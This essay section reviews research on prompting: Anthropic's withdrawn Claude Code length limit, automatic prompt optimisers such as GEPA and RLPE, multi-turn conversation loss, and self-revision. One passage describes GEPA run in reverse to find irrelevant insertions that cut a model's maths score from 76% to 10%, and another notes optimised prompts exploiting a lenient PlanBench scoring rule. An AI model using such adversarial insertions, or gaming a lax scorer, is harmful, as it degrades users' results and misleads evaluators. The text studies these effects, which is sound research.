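Critics are largely right that people choose between phrasings by guess-and-check. The criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because blind prompting involves hardly any checking. A chemist who screens a thousand compounds can't predict which will work either, but the screening still takes skill. The skill is in choosing what to measure, which a team with every advantage got wrong in 2026.

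### An instruction that passed its tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added one instruction to its coding agent's system prompt and withdrew it four days after release. In early 2026 Anthropic was preparing the agent, Claude Code, for Opus 4.7, a new model that wrote more than its predecessor. The company said the extra length made the model smarter on hard problems but also used more tokens. Among other measures to shorten the output, the team told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a step such as opening a file or running a command) and to keep final responses within 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

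The team tested the change for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model on April 16. By then users had been complaining about Claude Code for more than a month, and the complaints had two other causes. On March 4 Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On March 26 it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

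During the investigation, the engineers used ablation: they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the length limits had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

This case strongly supports scepticism about prompting. The people who wrote the instruction had built the product, worked for the company that trained the model and had weeks to test two sentences. They still failed to foresee the harm, and their first tests missed it. An ordinary user with the same problem could not have run ablations and would probably have blamed the model or bad luck.

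Hashimoto's side can reply that measurement also found the fault. Discussing good phrasing would not have separated one harmful instruction from the rest of a long system prompt, or from two unrelated changes. The direction of the effect also makes sense. The instruction was an information change, because it set a new standard for the output, and Anthropic already believed that the model's longer writing helped it with hard problems. But nobody could have worked out from the text how large the loss would be, or whether the saving would justify it.

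The sample-size formula makes the first failure less surprising. Near 70% accuracy, a three-point drop takes hundreds or thousands of tasks to detect, and each coding task takes an agent many steps. The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about the second result. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained or how many evaluations it ran, and a team that tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared with both models. The company also says that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time measures the line's effect alongside the others, so it can't show what the line would do in a different prompt.

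Anthropic changed its testing afterwards. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continues the ablations, and limits model-specific instructions to the model they are for. It also gives any change that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and a gradual release.

### Programs that search for prompts

A program that can score prompts can also search for better ones. Such a program, called a prompt optimiser, proposes, scores and revises prompts automatically. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) presented an early one called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives a language model a few inputs with the right outputs and has it suggest many instructions that could have produced them. It scores each instruction on a sample of questions, drops the weakest, and tests the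 rest on more questions until it has selected one. On 24 simple language tasks, the selected instructions did as well as or better than human-written ones. Repeatedly asking the model for variations on the best candidates added little.

Yang and colleagues' program, OPRO, gives a model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample questions, and prompts it to write better ones. The model writes eight new instructions, the program scores them, and the loop repeats for up to 200 rounds. On the school maths problems, this produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised PaLM 2-L's score from 34.0% with no instruction to 80.2%.

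This experiment is probably the source of the deep-breath tip in ava's post, but the evidence for the tip is weaker than the score suggests. The program put the phrase at the start of the model's own answer, as text for the model to continue, which isn't how people normally use a chatbot. Another instruction, "Break this down", scored 79.9%, only about four fewer correct answers out of 1,319. Yang and colleagues also list the instruction with the highest test score from each search, so some of the deep-breath phrase's lead is probably luck.

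### Criticism as feedback

APE and OPRO use only the number of right answers as feedback. Later optimisers also use written explanations of what went wrong. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) modelled *TextGrad* on neural network training, with written criticism in place of the gradient. A model answers a question using the current prompt, and a second model call criticises the answer. A third call uses the criticism to explain how the prompt should change, and a fourth rewrites the prompt.

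One prompt began as a request to think step by step and give a number. The optimised version contained instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the list, and check that every item was relevant to the question. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The new prompt describes a method for this kind of problem, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky phrase.

The criticism needn't be true to be useful, however. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines puzzles about who is telling the truth, in which the right answer is sometimes "unknown". An optimiser wrote a prompt stating, in capitals, that the puzzles "ALWAYS" had definite answers. That was false, but a more accurate prompt did worse, because the model would often stop early and answer "unknown". The false statement seems to have helped by keeping the model working on the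 problem.

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, combines written feedback with a more careful choice of which prompt to revise. It works like this:

1. Set some questions aside for scoring, and record the starting prompt's score on each.
2. For every scoring question, find the prompts with the best result so far. Drop any prompt that another equals everywhere and beats somewhere.
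3. Pick one of the remaining prompts at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
4. Run it on a few training questions, and keep the model's reasoning along with any error messages or other feedback.
5. Have a language model read this record, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
6. Try the new prompt on the same few questions. If it improves, run it on all the scoring questions and add it to the collection.
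7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average.

Steps 2 and 3 keep a prompt if it is the only one that solves a hard question, even if its average score is poor. On four benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad reached 59.1 and MIPROv2 reached 58.7.

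The prompts explain much of the success. One task was to write a second search query after a first search had found only part of an answer. The starting prompt was a single line that named the input and output. GEPA's version ran to about a page and included what a new employee would also have needed to know. It explained that the first search had used the original question, so the new query should look for whatever was still missing, and it gave the example of a summary that states the population of a small parish when the question asks about the wider region.

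As expected, this kind of information carried over between models. Prompts that GEPA had developed on the Qwen model, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search to look for additions that would make a model fail without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included the length of the Nile and the facts that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. With these facts mixed into the instructions, GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer. Few people would write such a prompt by accident, but it shows that irrelevant text could still ruin a capable model's output in 2025.

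### How much the extra machinery adds

All these programs write candidate prompts and keep the best, so a good result doesn't show that their more sophisticated parts helped. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) removed those parts to test their contribution. The control program shows a model some random examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt and keeps it if it beats the current best. It never examines failures or revises a prompt, which makes it very similar to APE.

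On GPT-4.1 Mini, this simple program matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks with 55% fewer trial runs, and it cost $7.70 on average, against $11.34. GEPA was six points better on questions that required several searches and also did better on one mathematics benchmark, while the simple program was better at following precise instructions. Chen ran the comparison only once, and he gave the simple program a much larger budget on one benchmark after a small budget produced a weak result. Even so, the result suggests that much of what optimisers achieve comes from trying many prompts and measuring them, which anyone with an evaluation set can do.

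Optimisers can also make prompts worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on eight recent models using chess puzzles. MIPROv2 and one other method scored below the unoptimised prompt more often than not. GEPA had one of the best average gains, but much of it came from one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The optimised prompts made all but one of the models more expensive to run. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that revisions that help on one benchmark often don't help on another.

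### A model trained to write prompts

These programs rely on a general-purpose model to write the candidates, and the model doesn't get better at it. In *RLPE* (Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering), Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) asked whether training could make a model better at writing prompts. They showed a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters ten attempts by another model, gpt-oss-20b, at questions from a benchmark. Each record contained the question, the reasoning, the reply, the verdict on it and the correct answer. The Qwen model then wrote one prompt for the whole benchmark.

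The Qwen model wrote eight new prompts for each set of ten attempts, and the reward for each prompt was gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with that prompt. Training made the Qwen model more likely to write prompts like those that scored above the average of the eight. It wrote 12,800 prompts in all, without any description from a person or another model of what a good prompt looks like.

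The researchers trained a separate copy on each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (logic puzzles), BBEH (hard reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). They kept a fourth, JustLogic, out of training altogether. In the final tests every prompt writer saw ten attempts at a time and wrote ten prompts. These are gpt-oss-20b's average scores, in per cent:

| Writer of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
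|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 9B, trained | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

On Enigmata and BBEH, the small trained model beat two of the leading models of summer 2026, as well as GEPA and TextGrad, which both used GPT-5.6 Sol to write their revisions. The small model clearly learned something from practice, because if the effects of prompts were arbitrary, a model that saw ten new attempts each time couldn't have improved at writing prompts for questions outside its training.

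But it had practised on about a thousand questions from the same benchmark, while the frontier models had seen only ten attempts. That advantage disappeared on JustLogic, where it hadn't practised. All three trained copies beat the untrained model there, by 3 to 4.4 points, and came close to Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was about five points ahead of the best of them. GEPA, which had thousands of the benchmark's questions to work with, reached 65.5%.

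On PlanBench, the trained model clearly lost to Claude Opus 5 and also finished behind GEPA (50.8%) and TextGrad (51.5%). The scoring rules make this result look slightly worse. In the version of the task used for training, any plan that worked counted as correct, however long. Many of the frontier models' prompts took advantage of this with instructions to put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks from scratch. The small model never found that method. After training, Singhal and colleagues switched to a version that accepted only the shortest plans. The switch lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 23.0 points and the trained model's by 15.9, so GPT-5.6 Sol had been ahead by about four points under the original rules. Recognizing that long plans weren't penalized takes some understanding of the task, which the small model hadn't gained from training on scores alone.

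The skill also depended on which model was to read the prompt. The researchers had the Enigmata-trained writer produce prompts for five other models, after showing it ten of each model's own attempts:

| Model that received the prompts | Average change, in points | Best of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 | not stated |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 | +8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 | not stated |
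| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 | not stated |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 | +2.8 |

The only large average gain was on a larger model from the same family as the one used in training. The best-of-ten figures are less encouraging than they look, because the researchers picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions. With 565 questions, chance could put the best of ten equally good prompts as much as three points above their average. But the gap for GPT-5 nano was more than seven points, which suggests that some prompts really were better than others. A user with an evaluation set could have looked for the better ones.

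The evidence that the writer also learned to revise prompts is weaker. When all the writers revised the untrained model's prompts for Enigmata, the trained writer improved them by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. But its revised prompts scored 49.9%, slightly below the 51.6% it achieved with prompts written from scratch, so it may have been replacing the prompts more than repairing them. When the writers revised their own prompts, almost all the gains were under three points. The exception was the untrained model on PlanBench, which gained about nine points from a low starting score.

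### Better prompts or longer reasoning

Singhal and colleagues print one prompt that the trained writer produced for BBEH during training, and it looks like a collection of the popular tricks that did badly in tests. It calls the model an "Advanced Reasoning Engine", uses headings in bold capitals such as "NO GUESSING" and "FULL COMPUTATION", forbids words like "probably" and "maybe", and tells the model to assume that every problem is solvable. Apart from the answer format, it contains almost no information about the questions.

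Training rewarded whole prompts, so it would have reinforced every habit that happened to appear in the successful ones, including the useless ones. The result therefore doesn't show that role-play and capitals work. Removing lines one at a time would show which ones matter, and the plainer ones probably matter most. They are instructions to trace every step, check the answer, and not call a problem too complex or "lower your effort". These sound like responses to a model that kept giving up and guessing.

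gpt-oss-20b might have done that because the researchers ran it at low reasoning effort, on benchmarks where its accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 15 points or more when they turned the effort up. They chose those benchmarks because they believe that a prompt works mostly by guiding the model's reasoning. But on such benchmarks, a prompt could also earn a large reward just by getting the model to think for longer. The gains of 16.8 points on Enigmata and 12.2 on BBEH are about what a higher effort setting might have produced without a new prompt.

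Han and Kim (2026) found something similar with other optimisers in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, using GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to write prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. One task was to answer questions that drew on several documents and return a JSON object "and nothing else". The optimised prompts nearly always kept the format instructions, but they led the model to write out its reasoning before the object much more often. The share of exact answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimiser.

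The test also limited each reply to 200 tokens, so 14% to 47% of the replies ended before the answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every reply contained an answer and accuracy rose further, to 55% to 64%. They didn't test the effect of the reasoning separately, but it seems likely that all three optimisers had produced a version of the old advice to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's April instruction had the opposite effect. It cut the text a model could write between steps and made its work worse.

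Longer reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation for RLPE. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the same kind of failures and could also have told the model to keep going, but their prompts helped less on two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma also ran at low effort, and the trained writer's prompts made them slightly worse on average. The writer seems to have learned what gets gpt-oss models in particular to keep working. A direct test would compare its prompts at low effort with the standard prompt at medium effort and count the tokens each uses.

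## Refining the answer over several turns

Most chatbot users read one answer and try again if it disappoints them, rather than building an evaluation set. They can try again in three ways, which differ in what new information the model receives and where that information comes from.

A user can correct the output in a follow-up message, for example by replying that a holiday plan involves too many train journeys. This adds information that the user may not have known themselves until they saw the plan. The model also processes its first answer again, which may or may not help.

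The user can instead rewrite the prompt and start a new conversation. The request then includes the limit on trains, and the rejected plan isn't in the model's context. Resending the old prompt in a new conversation adds no information, but random sampling will still usually produce a different answer.

The user can also ask the model to check and improve its own work. Unless the model can run a program or look something up, it gets no new outside information, so any improvement has to come from what it writes about its own answer.

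### Recognising a good answer

Suppose a prompt produces a good answer 40% of the time, and someone runs it four times in separate conversations. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good answer is:

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

Someone refining an answer over several turns only needs to recognise a good answer, not to know which wording works best or why. This helps explain how people can get useful work out of language models without being able to predict the effect of a phrase.

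But people also accept bad answers. Suppose a user keeps trying until an answer satisfies them, and accepts every good answer but also a fraction f of the bad ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted answers that are good is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 40%, the results are:

| Share of bad answers the user accepts | Average number of attempts | Share of accepted answers that are good |
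|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 57% |
| All | 1.0 | 40% |

Someone who accepts half of the bad answers finishes sooner, but 43% of what they keep is bad. Being willing to try more times doesn't help, because they stop at the first answer they like. Better judgement would help them more than a much better prompt. Raising the success rate from 40% to 70% would increase the share of good answers among those they keep to 82%, while using the original prompt and accepting only a tenth of the bad answers would increase it to 87%.

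All these users end up satisfied, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well they are doing. Judging answers also depends heavily on domain knowledge. Someone who can't read German, for example, won't know which version of a German letter to send, however many they ask for.

The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A 40% success rate could also mean that the model always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the others, in which case four attempts are no better than one. This is likely when the prompt leaves out something the model can't guess. The user then needs to add the missing information, and can often identify it by reading the bad answers.

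### What the AI Fluency Index counts

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. (A footnote gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake.) A Claude model assessed each conversation for eleven behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use, such as clarifying the goal, giving examples and checking facts. Another was iteration, meaning that the user built on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response.

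Users iterated in 85.7% of the conversations. Those conversations showed an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in conversations without iteration. Users were also 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning when they iterated, and four times as likely to point out that some context was missing.

About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document or a working program. In these, users gave more direction: they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. If a polished appearance makes people accept more bad answers, the arithmetic above suggests that their results could be much worse. But Anthropic points out that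 people may have checked the artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and treat the first response as a starting point. The index is weak support for this advice, because it counts behaviours and doesn't measure whether the user got a good result. Someone who sends eight corrections and then gives up would score higher than someone who gets the right answer with one careful prompt. The sample contained only conversations with several exchanges, so the second person probably wouldn't be in it, and 85.7% isn't the share of all conversations that involve iteration.

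Anthropic also acknowledges that the link between iteration and the other behaviours is only a correlation. Harder tasks could cause both. Length could also explain much of the link, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to show each behaviour. Suppose the ten other behaviours are equally common, so that an average of 1.33 means a 13.3% chance of each. If a conversation twice as long gives each behaviour a second, independent chance, the probability rises to 1 − 0.867², or about 25%. The average would then be about 2.5, which is most of the increase from 1.33 to 2.67.

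Length is a less convincing explanation for the 5.6-fold difference in how often users questioned Claude's reasoning. But such questioning overlaps with the definition of iteration, since a user who asks Claude to justify its answer has not simply accepted the first response.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Experiments that do measure results give a less favourable picture of long conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of about 600 complete requests into pieces. In one complete request, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. A small GPT model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal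 next and rephrasing it to suit the conversation.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each request ten times. On average, the models lost 39% of their performance when a request was split across several messages. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When all the pieces were listed in a single message, the models kept 95% of their performance, so splitting the request hadn't removed much information.

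The scoring should have favoured the split requests. Each conversation received the score of its best answer, so a request in five pieces gave the model up to five chances, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper. But the models wasted many of these chances by answering too early and filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on their own wrong answers even after the missing facts arrived.

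The models could often still do the task on a lucky run. For each request, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. Splitting the requests over several turns lowered the 90th percentile by only 16% on average, but it more than doubled the gap between the percentiles. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, many more requests therefore succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't solve this inconsistency.

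The researchers also tried reminding the model of what the user had already told it. These are the average scores of two models on four of the tasks:

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
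| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when a new conversation opened with the full list of pieces, but only 76.6 when the list came at the end of a conversation that had already gone through them. The model had the same information in both cases, but the second conversation also included its own earlier answers, which seem to have lowered the score.

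The simulated user is the weakest part of the experiment. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that this user never corrects a wrong assumption. A real person who saw an answer that ignored the melting would probably say so. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than their simulations, because people misunderstand terms, get frustrated and don't always supply everything the model needs.

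Neither side has shown how large the loss is in ordinary use. But the simulated user had the whole request from the start, while many real users discover what they want by reading a first answer. The experiment therefore shows that holding back information one already has makes the results worse, not that correcting an answer is a mistake.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had tested these models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

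Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss when ten models answered factual questions using a search system. Spreading a question over several messages lowered the average score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. The best model, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points, but Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

In this experiment, most of that loss came from rewording the question rather than from adding turns. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewriting the question as a list of clues in a single message lowered the score by 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several messages recovered 0.6. The list made it harder for some of the search systems, especially one that matches keywords, to find the right documents, while the extra messages gave them more chances to search. Without a search system, rewriting the question lowered the score by 2.5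 points, and spreading it over several turns lowered it by another 1.5.

Developers may be able to fix this problem through training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would if it were given all at once. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### A detailed prompt or a round of questions

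People who don't know what to put in a prompt can tell the model to ask them questions first. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared this with a bare prompt and with a prompt written from a short checklist covering the model's role or rules, the context and the form of the answer. Three people each used one chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Grok) for summaries, explanations, travel plans and code, and scored the answers out of 8. The average score was 5.67 for bare prompts, 6.67 when the model asked questions first and 7.50 for checklist prompts.

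Ghosh presents this as a test of structure, but the prompts also differ in how much information they give. One bare prompt was "Generate code for user input." The checklist version specified a Python program that tests whether a string is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and capital letters. No chatbot could have guessed that task from the bare prompt, and three short questions might not have revealed it either.

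The evidence is also thin. Each method had only 24 trials, and the raters knew which method had produced each answer. The ranking varied by chatbot. On Claude, the questions did slightly better than the checklist (7.38 against 7.25), but on Grok they did much worse (5.50 against 7.38). Nobody followed up a weak answer to a bare prompt, so the experiment didn't test how well correcting an output works. Still, its results, like those from split requests, suggest that people who know what they want should say so at the start.

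### Asking the model to revise its own work

Research on self-revision has produced conflicting results since 2023, when Madaan and colleagues reported improvements from Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning problems without outside feedback.

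*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) mentions critics' finding that some reported gains from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. If a program checks the answer key and asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong, revision can fix mistakes but can never spoil a right answer. A user without an answer key may ask the model to revise a right answer and get a wrong one back.

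Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems, from law essays to mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. In one condition the models could revise their answers without any help, and in the other they learned after each version which items they had missed. These are the percentages of answers that passed:

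| Model | First version | Fifth version, no help | Fifth version, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |

The models could evidently correct their answers, but they couldn't tell what needed correcting. When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the missed items, the models corrected those and made little progress on the rest. The feedback may have been unusually helpful, because the researchers wrote many of the checklists from model answers, so an item could give away part of the solution. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the whole checklist but no verdict on its own answer. A user who can say what a good answer requires may therefore get much of the benefit without finding each fault.

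Self-revision works much better when the model can check its own answer. Stav and colleagues gave five models puzzles that required setting variables to true or false to make a logical formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Self-revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

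On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, by contrast, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell. Like the user who can't judge an answer's quality, Haiku keeps revising here but is about as likely to discard a good answer as a bad one.

These results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra time. Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with a second independent attempt or with longer reasoning before the first answer, either of which might have produced similar gains. Some work is also hard to check. A prompt, for instance, is hard to judge without running it, which may be why the prompt writers in the RLPE experiment mostly gained less than three points from revising their own prompts. Outside material can partly make up for the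 difficulty of checking. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction was steadier when models could consult external sources.

### When to continue and when to restart

Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation, while Laban and colleagues advise them to start a new one if the model gets lost. The better choice depends partly on whether the earlier answers are still useful.

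*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in real chats by generating replies with different amounts of the history. Replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Deleting the whole history made the replies much worse. About 36% of the users' later messages needed no history, so users could have sent them in a new chat.

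Earlier answers also introduced errors. A Claude model examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found that earlier answers had contaminated 14% of them. In one chat, a user asked for clustering code that used UMAP, a method of reducing data to fewer dimensions, and later asked for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. The new code kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. When the old answer was removed, GPT-5.2 wrote the code correctly. The most common fault was continuing the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something different.

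Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and every fault they retested disappeared. They take this as evidence that the content of the answers caused the faults, not just the length of the chat. But this result was almost certain, because a model can't repeat a false fact from an answer that is no longer there.

Continuing the conversation makes sense when most of the answer is worth keeping, or when the correction refers to part of it, such as the second of five references. The correction should name the fault or state the standard, since the RefineBench models did far better with specific feedback than without it. The correction should also be right. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that, in simulated medical dialogues, larger models could hold on to a correct answer but had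 trouble continuing to decline when the user kept proposing answers that were all wrong.

Starting a new conversation is better when a mistake returns after the user has corrected it, or when the requirements are scattered over many messages. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to a new chat. Reading that summary first is worthwhile, because the model may have listed one of its own assumptions as a requirement. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) investigates an option between continuing and restarting, which is to find the turn where the conversation went wrong and repair it from there. Users can do this by hand in chat programs that let them edit an earlier message.

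If the prompt seems complete but the answer is poor, the user can send the same prompt again in a new conversation, though this is worth doing only a few times. If a prompt succeeds 40% of the time, four independent attempts will all fail only 13% of the time, so four failures are a reason to suspect that the prompt leaves something out or that the task is too hard for the model.

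## Whether people get better at prompting

Someone has become better at prompting only if their next task takes fewer tries or ends in a better result. Getting a good answer on the fourth try doesn't by itself show that. Few experiments measure this improvement directly, but researchers have watched beginners write prompts, compared how people write for weak and strong models, and tested people before and after a lesson.

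### How untrained people prompt

The best-known study of beginners is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), in which people who weren't AI experts tried to design a chatbot by writing its prompt. The participants made little systematic progress. They drew general conclusions from a single reply and didn't test the chatbot in enough different situations. They also wrote to the model much as they would to a person, sometimes adding "please", and relied on instructions more than examples.

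Leaving out examples now matters less because recent models often need fewer of them, but judging a prompt by a single reply is still a mistake.

Later researchers found similar habits. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who asked a chatbot for help with software such as Excel. One thought it worked the "same as a search engine". Several dismissed guidelines on prompting as "not necessary", because they could revise their own prompts faster. Four pasted in the whole task with some sample data, without first working out what it required. This gives the model all the available information, and a current model might do well with it, though it looked lazy in 2024.

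Beginners also have trouble when a program can check the result. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions and found that they struggled to write and revise prompts for code. According to the summary in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026), the students solved only 57% of the problems, usually after several attempts.

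These failures may occur because beginners lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations and found that the information students included in their prompts mattered more than the terms they used.

### Writing for a better model

The largest experiments on how people adapt their prompts used image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran two of them, with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

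In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 target images as closely as possible. In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 people each designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its stronger successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote the prompt. Participants didn't know which version they had, or that a program might rewrite their prompts. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best-performing fifth of participants earned an $8 bonus. The models had no memory of earlier prompts, so every prompt had to be complete.

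To score the copies, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and had a neural network measure their similarity to the target. The logos had no target, so GPT-4.1 nano compared nearly 21 million pairs of images, choosing the image in each pair that better satisfied the brief. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converted these choices into a score for each image. The researchers tried to check the results against human judges, but the humans often disagreed too much to be a reliable standard.

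People with DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks. The model's strength could explain this, but so could differences in the prompts they wrote. To separate these causes, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Any improvement had to come from the model, because the prompts were the same. The researchers then measured the effect of the prompts by comparing these results with those from prompts written by people who had used DALL-E 3 all along.

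| Source of the gain | Copying an image (similarity) | Designing a logo (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, same prompts | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Prompts adapted to the stronger model | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
| Total | 0.0164 | 0.808 |

In the copying task, changes in how people prompted accounted for about half of the gain. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 were 24% longer than those written for DALL-E 2, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably described more of the picture. On DALL-E 2, these longer prompts did no better than the prompts written for it. People evidently noticed that the newer model could use more information, and gave it more.

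However, the estimate that adaptation supplied half of the total gain is very uncertain. Jahani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.024 for the effect of adapted prompts, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Adaptation could therefore have supplied anywhere from 6% to 90% of the gain. In the logo task, the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

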